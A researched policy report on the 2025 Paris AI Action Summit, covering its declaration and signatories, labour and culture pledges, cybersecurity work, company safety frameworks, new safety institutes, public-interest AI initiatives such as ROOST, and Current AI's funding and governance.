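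Other counts are higher. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two regional bodies, for a total of 63. Reporters Without Borders gives 62, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. A few governments probably joined after 11 February. The safest number to compare with the 28 countries at Bletchley is 58, because a published list names all 58.

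Most of the growth in signatories came from the EU. All 27 members signed in Paris, up from six at Bletchley, which accounts for 21 of the net increase of 30 countries. The number of signatories from outside the EU rose only from 22 to 31. Seven African countries signed, up from three, as did the African Union Commission. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had signed at Bletchley but were missing from the corrected list, as were the United States and Britain.

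The American and British governments had different reasons for refusing to sign. Washington gave none at first, Reuters reported, but an unnamed official told the Financial Times that the Americans objected to the language on international collaboration and multilateralism, according to The Wire. Vice-President JD Vance made the wider disagreement plain on 11 February, when he told the leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", free from ideological bias and good for workers. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised the EU's rules on online content and privacy. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, apparently meaning China, as Hallam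 noted in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The British government agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and an answer to "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated these reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. The complaint about security has some basis, since the Paris statement omitted the Bletchley passages on cybersecurity and biotechnology. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans, but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. China signed, to the surprise of some observers, although nothing in the text required it to change its behaviour.

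The Trump administration did sign the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. China was also among the 86 countries that signed. Dawn reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics thought it too generic to protect the public.

### The pledge and the observatories on work

More than 70 employers signed a "Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work" at the summit, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). UNI is an international federation of service-sector unions. The employers made commitments on three subjects:

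- collective bargaining and consultation with unions;
- training, so that workers can keep up as AI changes their jobs;
- better labour standards in the AI supply chain, which includes the people who label and check the data that developers use to train models.

The pledge goes further than the governments' statement, which mentions "social dialogue" (talks between employers and workers) as something AI might help to foster. It also makes clear who has to act, because each employer signed for itself. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, welcomed the pledge and called for concrete action in the "days and weeks" after the summit. She described it as a complement to regulation, not a replacement.

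The follow-up has been modest. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*, a paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, proposes that France and Canada set up a neutral forum to help develop voluntary indicators for the pledge. These would let outsiders compare what companies do with what they promised. The proposal suggests that the employers signed without an agreed way to measure their progress.

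The observatories at least began with some practical work. The French Ministry of Labour (2025) presented the network at an event in February 2025, where Sarah Darrall, a British official, introduced an international survey of workers about AI and the labour market. Britain was therefore helping with one of the statement's three actions in the same month that it refused to sign, which was consistent with its claim to agree with much of the text.

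The programme of a February 2026 conference, published by Arborus (2026), a French organisation that promotes equality at work, set aside an hour and three-quarters for lessons from the network's observatories. Earlier that morning, a researcher from the European Commission was to present a report on digital monitoring and software that manages staff, with a response from the European Trade Union Confederation. *The 2025 annual report of the Network of Labs* (Kumar, 2026) covers five labs doing similar research on AI at work, including France's LaborIA, in a separate network run from the French research institute Inria.

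French unions wanted more than research. Force Ouvrière, one of the country's main union confederations, spoke at a labour ministry conference marking the summit's anniversary, and joined the international and European union confederations in asking for concrete measures to help workers. Its press release, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, was subtitled "enfin des actes ?" ("action at last?").

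### The charter on culture

The creative industries asked for more than any other group. On 10 February their organisations released an international charter on culture and innovation. Publishers Weekly counted 38 signatories, while the list in AEPO-ARTIS's *International charter on 'Culture and Innovation'* (2025) has 39. The signatories represent composers, actors, journalists, translators, film producers, record companies and publishers, among others. One of them, CISAC, represents 227 authors' societies with five million creators.

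Their argument was about training data. Developers train generative models on enormous collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and the people who made these works often do not know whether a developer has used them. The charter has five principles:

1. Developers must respect copyright, and must make a diligent effort to find out what rightsholders want and abide by it.
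2. They should tell rightsholders fully which protected works they used for training.
3. They should be encouraged to negotiate licences.
4. Rightsholders should receive fair payment for the use of their work.
5. Anyone who breaks these principles should face effective sanctions.

The principles depend on one another. A songwriter who cannot find out whether a model was trained on her songs has no way to ask for a licence fee, and without sanctions a developer has less reason to tell her. The charter also differs from the governments' statement by demanding sanctions. The statement has no penalties and mentions intellectual property only as one subject for "global reflection".

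The organisations supported their case with texts from the OECD, the UN and the G7 group of rich democracies, some of which already encouraged safeguards for copyright. Those texts are mostly voluntary, and the charter cannot make them binding. Every signatory on AEPO-ARTIS's list represents people or companies in the creative and media industries. No AI developer signed, nor did any government that could impose the sanctions.

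## What remained of AI safety on the Paris programme

The Paris statement has very little on the dangers of AI, but a fair amount of safety work took place in and around the summit. Most of it was in technical meetings, side events and company announcements, away from the leaders' session.

### The trust track

Guillaume Poupard's track, "trust in AI", officially covered what remained of the Bletchley agenda. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Bletchley had started the scientific work, and the next step was to build open technical tools and agree on common standards. The organisers also promised results on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, and information manipulation, and said the summit would review the safety commitments that leading companies had already made.

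Cybersecurity produced the clearest results. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, wrote a risk analysis called *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) and presented it at the scientific conference on 7 February. Nineteen foreign partners and five French public bodies co-signed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was among them, but on 11 February the British government refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because the statement contained too little about national security.

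ANSSI's main point was that an AI system is still software. In its press release, ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the agency judged that the most credible attacks were the old ones, such as taking over an administrator's account or exploiting a flaw in a component. It also described three kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

- **Poisoning.** The attacker alters the training data or the model. Someone could teach a warehouse's camera system to ignore anyone wearing a certain colour, so that the alarm never sounds.
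- **Extraction.** The attacker recovers confidential data from a trained system, such as a drug company's vaccine formula.
- **Evasion.** The attacker leaves the system alone and changes what goes into it, for instance by adjusting the details of a fraudulent bank transfer until the fraud detector accepts it.

ANSSI thought these attacks less likely in the near future than ordinary hacking, and noted that the warehouse example would take a lot of preparation. It was more concerned that when an AI system behaves strangely, the root cause is hard to find, so investigators may be unable to confirm or rule out an attack quickly. ANSSI therefore wanted designers to plan for long periods without the AI component.

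On 11 February, while the leaders met, nearly 250 specialists in AI and cybersecurity rehearsed their response to an attack on an AI system and its suppliers. The main aim was to help the two professions understand each other. In the lessons it published that September, ANSSI (2025) also listed the aim of exploring how organisations could share information about serious incidents.

Other groups used the week to launch related work. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025) proposes a five-step method, drawing on existing cybersecurity policy, for deciding what governance AI risks need. Euronews (2025) reported that ROOST, a new non-profit backed by the founders of Discord, OpenAI and Roblox, promised free open-source tools for online safety, including tools that make it easier to report child sexual abuse material. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes,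 also lists a declaration on keeping humans in control of weapons that use AI, a subject the main statement does not cover.

Some of this work was overdue, but most of it dealt with a different problem from the one discussed at Bletchley. ANSSI's analysis is about protecting AI systems from attackers, not about what the systems might do themselves or help someone else do. A company could follow all of ANSSI's advice and still release a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. Vincent Strubel, who runs ANSSI, wanted a factual discussion of risks and opportunities, far from "merchants of fear" and "merchants of dreams".

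### Bengio's report and the side events

The International AI Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the summit. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* highlights two of the report's conclusions: future AI progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and methods for managing the risks were at an early stage but could improve.

France's minister for AI had co-written the foreword to the International AI Safety Report, but the report had little place on the official programme. Wildeford, an AI forecaster who wanted governments to build on it, complained that the organisers had pushed it into a side event and then ignored it. CSIS gave a similar but milder account, in which Bengio seemed to be everywhere at the side events, while safety had largely disappeared from the official documents and leaders played it down in their speeches. The Paris statement does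 not mention the report.

An attendee who preferred the French approach had the same impression. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*, the attendee's account, praises the summit for looking to "tools not rules" and calls Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with that. It also repeats a former Chinese ambassador's verdict on Bengio's report, "TL:DR" (too long, didn't read).

Researchers discussed the gravest risks at the side events. CSIS put the number of these at around 100 over about ten days. The French government organised some, and other groups organised the rest independently. Some events dealt with new risks from frontier AI, especially loss of human control, but heads of government did not have to attend them. The press kit gives the subjects of two side events on 11 February: AI and democracy, and AI's effect on the environment.

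Bengio's group continued its work regardless of its reception in Paris. In November 2025 it published an update on safeguards and risk management, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel.

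The biggest change was in scope. The first edition had covered a wider range of harms. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the new edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, and sets out specific scenarios and forecasts to help governments picture what might happen. The scientists made this change while the summits were taking on more subjects.

### The companies' safety frameworks

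The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due on the opening day in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul promise as drawing on them. According to Wildeford, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI produced new frameworks in the run-up to Paris. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Its December list also has twelve: those seven plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia.

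The deadline seems to have worked. Bengio's group noted in November 2025 that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks that year. Since METR had already counted twelve by March, most of the new ones probably appeared within a few weeks of the summit.

Mistral was the embarrassing exception for the hosts, having published nothing by the deadline. Wildeford was more worried that nobody seemed to care, since a voluntary promise works only if a company faces consequences for breaking it. Mistral was still missing from METR's list in December.

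On 19 February The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published a document. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group considered the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several with addressing the risks that safety researchers worry about most.

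In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the signatories, who by then numbered twenty, had still not published a framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a set of domestic commitments from 2024 in which 17 Chinese developers promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines".

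OpenAI's framework shows how these documents are supposed to work. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

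Other frameworks are looser. METR compared all twelve in December 2025, using updated versions of several, and found the following:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Measures to limit misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Security for the model itself, to prevent theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

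The missing thresholds matter most, because thresholds were the core of the Seoul promise. METR found none at Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. The companies' frameworks also cover different dangers. Naver and xAI name loss of control as a risk, while Meta and G42 omit it. Both Meta and G42 cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta also covers chemical weapons.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same number of frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They considered it more serious that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it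 had done what it promised.

That vagueness matters more now that lawmakers have begun to build on the frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk.

The Paris summit did little with these commitments. According to CSIS, many of the companies had met them by February, but none presented its framework at the event. They talked about innovation and promoted new products instead. Despite the planned stocktaking, the Paris statement only "notes" the commitments. The French could have spent an hour asking each company what it had published and what its thresholds were, but they would then have had to explain why Mistral had nothing to present.

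### New safety bodies in France and China

According to InDiplomacy, Clara Chappaz announced France's own safety institute, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, shortly before the summit. She said it would help people understand AI models and use them with confidence. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, runs it with the economy ministry.

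INESIA is a partnership between four existing bodies: ANSSI, which handles cybersecurity; Inria, which does computer science research; PEReN, which gives the government technical advice on regulating digital platforms; and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. LNE (2025) reports that it had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. INESIA could therefore draw on experienced staff from the start, although testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities differs from testing an image classifier.

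Funding came more slowly. The Cour des comptes found that the government had set aside €36 million for evaluating models and making them secure, including the creation of INESIA, about a third of the British institute's initial funding. By 30 June 2025 the government had not committed or paid any of this money, or chosen an agency to administer it. The state had committed the full budgets of the six other programmes in the auditors' table, which were for trustworthy, energy-saving or embedded AI, but the comparison is a little unfair to INESIA because those programmes were older. Five months after its launch, the institute was running on its members' existing resources.

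The auditors were still fairly proud of INESIA, noting that France was the only EU country to belong to the international network of safety institutes and to be setting up its own institute. Wildeford also welcomed INESIA, but worried that governments were relabelling existing organisations without giving them new staff or money. He made the same criticism of a new Indian institute, and thought such arrangements could cause friction between the organisations involved.

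China's new body, which Wildeford calls the Chinese AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has a similar structure. He describes it as a consortium of eight major Chinese institutions, and thought it had good support among Chinese AI developers and a fairly technical focus on evaluation. CSIS presents it as China's answer to calls for a safety institute, but notes that it works somewhat differently from the British and American ones. China had stayed out of much of the earlier safety work, and the association at least gave foreign institutes a recognised group of Chinese experts to talk to.

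### The British institute's new name

A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was the first of its kind, so the change looked like a judgment on the whole series of summits. CSIS suggests a connection by introducing the renaming with "Indeed" directly after describing how safety had faded from the official summit, but it offers no evidence that the summit caused the change.

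The timing is the only real argument that the Paris summit led Britain to rename its institute, and it is weak. A government is unlikely to decide on and complete such a change within days, so ministers had probably decided before they went to Paris. The new name also fits Britain's complaint that the Paris statement neglected national security. A government that simply wanted to follow the French would have had little reason to make that complaint or to choose the word "security".

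American influence is at least as plausible an explanation for the British change. CSIS reports rumours during the summit that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name as well. So the word was losing favour in Washington at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with France. The summit may have made the British change easier to announce.

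## Public-interest AI: the idea, the Paris Charter and the smaller partnerships

At the Paris summit, public-interest AI took the central place that safety had held at Bletchley. The term means AI built, funded or governed for public benefit and not mainly for profit, with open data and tools and some form of accountability. Its supporters start from the economic argument that companies will not supply some of what useful AI depends on, even when it is worth far more than it costs. Apart from Current AI, the main results in Paris were the charter and several smaller partnerships that used the summit to launch or find backers.

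### Why companies leave gaps

African languages are a good example. People in Africa speak more than 2,000 local languages, but the internet has over 2,500 times more data in English than in all local African languages combined, according to a study cited in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025). A speech-recognition system learns from recordings with matching transcripts. Many African languages are mainly spoken, so somebody has to record the speakers, write down what they say and check the results.

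Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation told Cheney that covering about 40 languages would take $50 million over four years, or roughly $1.25 million per language. Suppose a dataset for one language costs that much, and ten organisations, such as a clinic, a bank and a farm advice service, would each gain $200,000 (an invented figure) from it. Together they would gain $2 million, so the dataset is worth making. But none of them would spend $1.25 million to gain $200,000, and each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

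A company could make the dataset and sell access to it, but it would have to find the ten customers and get an average of $125,000 from each, and some of the most useful ones, such as the clinic, may have almost no money. If it published the dataset instead, everyone could use it for free, including its competitors. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep out people who have not paid. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, so the usual solution is for governments or charities to pay for them.

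The gaps can do harm. Brey described an HIV chatbot for girls and women in South Africa whose developers found that the underlying language models did not recognise a common local word for a sexually transmitted disease in men. A user who typed that word might have received irrelevant or wrong advice.

Similar reasoning applies to independent audits, which mostly help the people a system affects, while the developer who pays for one may get only bad publicity. Computing power is different, because a chip busy with one job cannot do another, and its owner can easily charge for its use. The case for sharing computers depends more on their price and on how few companies control them.

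### Four meanings of the term

People use "public-interest AI" in at least four ways, and a system can meet one of these tests while failing the others.

| Meaning | What qualifies | Example | Position in the Paris Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | A public body owns the system | A state supercomputer | Not required |
| Open source | Anyone may use, inspect and change it | A free speech dataset | One of the main principles |
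| Public funding | Taxpayers pay for it, whoever owns it | An aid agency's grant to a start-up | No amount promised |
| Public benefit | It helps people, whoever owns or funds it | A private company's tool for farmers | The overall aim |

A secret police database could pass the tests of public ownership and public funding. Mistral releases open models, but does so as a business. "Public benefit" is the broadest meaning and the easiest to claim, since almost every AI company says its products help people.

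### The Paris Charter

*The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025) sets public benefit as the aim and openness as one of the main ways to reach it. Ten countries endorsed the charter: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Paris statement lists all of them except Switzerland as founders of the public-interest AI platform.

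The charter has three sets of principles:

- **Openness.** The governments argue that openness helps science, innovation and competition. They complain that it currently depends on a few companies' decisions to open their models partly, and they want a wider range of open models, tools and standards.
- **Accountability.** This should cover the design, development and deployment of AI. It relies on enforcing existing national and international rules, and on giving researchers, regulators and civil society the means to do their work.
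- **Participation and transparency.** The governments treat both as conditions for democratic control, and promise that affected communities will be able to take part in deliberations.

The endorsing countries wrote that the "main bottleneck" for public-interest AI was good data with proper rules for its use, rather than a lack of affordable computing power, as most people had assumed. They favoured smaller models that meet a specific local need, since these take less data, computing power and energy. This approach suits countries that cannot afford a frontier model, and it makes language datasets a sensible place to start. The governments also ruled out AI in areas where it would be incompatible with international human rights law, a firmer limit than anything in the Paris statement.

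The ten governments promised to identify their contributions and agree on shared objectives by 30 June 2025. A government could meet this deadline just by writing a list. In May 2025 the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025) described the ten as having committed to support Current AI, but the charter does not name it. In the charter, the governments "support the establishment of a global initiative" but promise it no money.

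### ROOST and online safety tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) gives online services free software for finding and removing harmful content. It grew out of work at Columbia University in New York and launched at the summit on 10 February. Its founding partners included Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The others were the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Project Liberty Institute and the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic group led by Martin Tisné. Tisné was also the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, so he helped both to organise the summit and to fund one of its results.

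Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Camille François's *Launching ROOST* gave the figure as $28 million and described a "market failure around safety technology". Large platforms build their own tools and keep them private, while small ones must buy expensive products, build their own or go without.

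One use of the tools is to detect child abuse images. When someone uploads a picture, software can compare its digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, a method called hash matching. Hash matching cannot catch new images, so a second program, a classifier, estimates how likely the picture is to show abuse. A trained person then has to review what the software flags, decide what to do, record the decision and report any abuse to the authorities. Many small companies lack the software for these later steps, even if they can get a detector.

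ROOST has released a good deal since Paris, partly by taking over software that already existed:

- **Osprey** came from Discord. It applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens and helps staff investigate coordinated abuse. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* (2026) marked its first full release early that year. Bluesky, a social network, uses it to process over 45 million events a day, according to a ROOST presentation.
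- **Coop** handles human review and reporting. ROOST bought the technology from a start-up called Cove in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves. A first version appeared in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June, as ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) recounts.
- **gpt-oss-safeguard** is an open model that OpenAI released with ROOST in 2025. It judges content against a policy that the user writes, according to François (2025), in *ROOST in Review*.
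- **A suicide-prevention guardrail**, which stops chatbots from encouraging suicide among young people, came out in an early version in July 2026. Mila (2026), a Montreal AI institute, developed it and released it with ROOST.

Most evidence of results comes from ROOST and its users. The messaging service Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60 per cent less than the alternatives, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). In its first two weeks with the software, Kyodo found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, a much larger, unnamed organisation estimated that Coop had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. These are individual cases, but they fit the economic argument that the software costs a lot to write and little to copy.

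At the end of 2025 François wrote that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. Coop and Osprey still worked separately when Coop 1.0 came out. In November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier for new abuse images that works with Coop, and published details of its accuracy. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not yet tested it on video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

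Most of this work is content moderation, which overlaps with AI safety only where AI produces the harmful material or a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Still, ROOST is one of the few Paris initiatives whose products anyone can download and test.

### The 50 projects

The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that works on international cooperation, received 770 applications from 111 countries and chose 50 AI projects to exhibit at the Grand Palais. The Forum's *Call for AI Projects* (2024) required applicants to have at least a pilot under way, which ruled out ideas on paper and purely academic research.

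The chosen projects included Visis, from Nigeria, which reads books aloud to blind people; AymurAI, in Argentina, which anonymises court records so that they can be published; and Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects speech recordings from volunteers. DISHA, a UN project, compares satellite images from before and after a disaster to find damage and direct aid, as one of its staff explained in GZERO Media's *Groundbreaking AI projects showcased at AI Action Summit in Paris*. Another project organised content moderators and data workers in Kenya to seek better pay and conditions.

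Of the 28 countries represented, 22 were in the global South, but Europe and North America supplied 26 of the 50 projects, according to the Forum's regional totals. Some of those 26 mainly served people elsewhere, such as an American project on cervical cancer screening in Africa.

The nine-member selection committee included a vice-president of Microsoft, which had built one of the chosen tools with the Carter Center, and the board chairman of ILDA, a Latin American group that also had a project on the list. These overlaps show how small the field of public-interest AI is, but they do not show favouritism, since committee members may have stood aside from those decisions.

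Winners received a booth, a chance to speak, contacts and a label from the Forum, and some could get help with travel, but they did not receive project funding. The exhibition therefore helped people find sponsors but did not itself fund what the market had failed to supply. The Paris Peace Forum's *2025 Activity Report* (2026) describes record press coverage, hundreds of media mentions and progress at two of the 50 winners. Dalil, a Lebanese fact-checking tool, expanded into Europe and passed 400 expert users, while the Mexican group behind Tech4Nature, which monitors jaguars, extended its work across Latin America. Both had joined a year-long support programme at the Forum before the summit, so only part of their progress can be credited to the summit.

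### The development funders

The AI for Development Funders Collaborative, which predates the summit, coordinates aid agencies and foundations that pay for AI work in poorer countries. Its members include the Gates Foundation, Community Jameel and the British, Canadian, German, Japanese and Swedish development agencies. The collaborative puts their total commitment at more than $100 million. USAID, the American aid agency, was also a member until the Trump administration dismantled it in early 2025.

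In Paris, donors from the group pledged $10 million for African languages, a fifth of what Brey thought necessary. They were also talking to Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, about making it a centre for the work. Several members of the collaborative have since funded a Masakhane African Languages Hub. In January 2026 the hub invited proposals for datasets in 50 languages, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). The backers were the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm and the British and Canadian agencies.

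A separate scheme, LINGUA Africa, offered grants of up to $250,000, with Microsoft as another partner. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications that August. It is too early to judge the awards by the datasets and tools they produce, but the number of applications suggests that the field was held back by a shortage of money rather than of people willing to do the work.

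Some members are also paying to find out whether such projects help people. J-PAL (2025) announced that in September 2025 Community Jameel, the British and Canadian agencies and two research organisations started a £2.75 million programme to gather evidence on AI for social good in Africa and Asia.

### Objections and replies

The idea of public-interest AI is vague, and the charter does little to clarify it. Its endorsers accept that the public interest "manifests differently for different communities, countries, and contexts", which is true but leaves every government free to apply the label as it likes. The 50 projects included a Canadian platform that helps manufacturers develop their intellectual property, which fits poorly with a charter on openness.

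A defender can reply that more precise tests exist. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which added Coop to its register in November 2026, checks software against nine indicators, including open licensing, clear ownership, privacy and doing no harm by design. An outsider can check whether software has an open licence, but not whether it serves "the public interest" without more specific criteria. Governments could attach similar conditions to their grants.

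Corporate funding raises a different problem. Hypertext, a South African technology site, welcomed ROOST's aims but doubted its prospects because of who had founded it. François stressed that ROOST was a non-profit with charitable founders and "not a corporate membership organization". Open code gives some further protection, because others can inspect it and continue the work if a sponsor leaves, but sponsors can still influence which problems ROOST tackles first.

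Sponsors might also prefer free tools to legal duties. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-source group OpenUK, told Tech.eu that open tools were "the only plausible route" to governing AI while allowing innovation, and contrasted them with the EU's "cumbersome" AI Act. ROOST has argued more moderately that laws may set the standard and open tools help smaller companies meet it. ROOST's argument is better, because a company that ignores child safety may not install a program just because it is free.

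Even a dataset with no corporate sponsor may help large companies most. Uyi Stewart of Data.org, a non-profit, warned Cheney that without trained African specialists, technology companies would download the language data and take most of the benefit. Brey wanted the data to be available to all model builders, including those companies, which could bring better products to African users sooner. Both are probably right, because anyone can use open data but those with computing power and engineers can do more with it. Grants for data therefore work best alongside money for training and computing.

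The most important objection for AI safety concerns open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Someone could then use the model to commit fraud, create abuse images or, if it were capable enough, get help making a weapon.

ROOST's *Open by Design* makes a good case that seeing the code of moderation software does not give attackers what they need to get around a platform's defences. Access can be narrower where the material is more sensitive. OpenAI offers its abuse-image classifier free, but only to organisations that apply and can review and report what they find. A small model for farm advice in Swahili is also unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. These arguments do not settle whether the most capable models should be open. The governments behind the charter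 want more open models, but they set no level of capability above which a developer should keep a model closed.

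## Current AI: its money, its governance and its work so far

Current AI, launched on 11 February 2025, is the largest public-interest AI project to come out of the Paris summit. It pays for datasets, open software and audits that companies have little reason to provide, and since early 2026 it has also built products with partners.

### The founder and the partners

Martin Tisné founded Current AI while he was Macron's envoy for public-interest AI. He also ran the AI Collaborative, which belongs to the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar (Kahn, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Fortune, 2025). He had therefore prepared the French government's plan, led one of the main funders and founded the organisation that would receive the money. By February 2026 he chaired Current AI, according to *Inclusive AI* (Digital Watch, 2026),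 a report and transcript of a Delhi summit session. It would have been better to separate these jobs because public money was involved, although donors often chair the charities they start.

At the launch, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) sorted the backers into four groups.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Core partners | The French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations |
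| Country partners | Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland |
| Supporters | Hugging Face, Instacart, the Norrsken Foundation, Pleias and Sakana AI |
| Champions | Eleven executives and investors, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn |

The champions signed an open letter that commits them to very little. Kahn took "supporters" to mean organisations that had promised less money than the core partners.

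Tisné told Kahn that countries other than the United States and China had more in common than they thought. But apart from the French government, every core partner is American or part of an American organisation. India is also not listed as a country partner, although it co-chaired the summit and endorsed the Paris Charter. India later became Current AI's first partner for a product.

### What the $400 million is

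The launch announcement describes a "$400 million investment" but does not divide it among the funders. France's share is the best documented. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026, puts it at €100 million, while other accounts give $100 million. At the exchange rate that made France's €109 billion in investment pledges worth $112 billion, €100 million was about $103 million. Either way, France promised roughly a quarter of the total.

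The other three quarters are harder to trace. An equal split among the six remaining core partners would be about $50 million each, but nothing shows that they divided it that way. It is also unclear whether the other eight governments promised any money. They "committed to supporting the partnership", but the announcement gives no amount for any of them. Some may have contributed, since Current AI said that "other leading governments" were among the investors.

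How much Current AI can spend each year also depends on whether the $400 million is an endowment or a set of pledges. Kahn called it an "initial endowment". An organisation invests an endowment and spends the returns, while trying to preserve the original sum. With returns of 5 per cent, $400 million would pay for $20 million of work a year, indefinitely. If the funders have instead pledged to pay in instalments, which Current AI spends as they arrive, $400 million would pay for $80 million of work a year for five years.

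The money was probably pledged rather than paid. The Next Web described it as "commitments" a year and a half after the launch, and an organisation with a fully paid endowment would have little reason to use that word. Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, has said of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders", so they expect no profit, and the launch announcement used "investment" loosely to mean grants.

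It is unknown how much of the $400 million Current AI has received. Neither the launch announcement nor The Next Web's article gives a figure or a payment timetable. Like the summit's much larger investment pledges, the $400 million is best treated as a promise that may take years to turn into spending.

The MacArthur Foundation wrote at the launch that Current AI aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, and Kahn reported the same target. By July 2025 Current AI described itself as backed by "over $400 million", and a year later The Next Web reported that commitments "now top $400m". The published total had therefore hardly changed in the 17 months since the launch. At an even pace, it would have reached about $700 million by then. Fundraising seldom goes at an even pace, and Current AI had no chief executive for most of that time, but it still has to raise about $2.1 billion by early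 2030 to meet its target.

The Next Web also words the target slightly differently, reporting that Current AI aims to "mobilise" $2.5 billion. That could include money partners spend themselves on joint projects, which would make the target easier to meet and harder to check.

### Legal form and leadership

Current AI called itself a "partnership" in its launch announcement, and Kahn's article called it a "foundation". In Delhi, Bdeir called it a public-private partnership, while The Next Web calls it a nonprofit. These descriptions can all be true, because a registered charity can carry out a partnership between governments and companies. But they don't establish where Current AI is registered, who appoints its board, or whether France's contribution gives the French state a vote. An organisation that funds work on accountability should make these basic facts easy to find.

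Current AI took almost a year to get a permanent leader. It had an interim committee by 13 May 2025, announced a closer partnership with Morocco on 2 July, and advertised for its first chief executive on 16 July (Current AI, 2025). Bdeir started as chief executive in January 2026.

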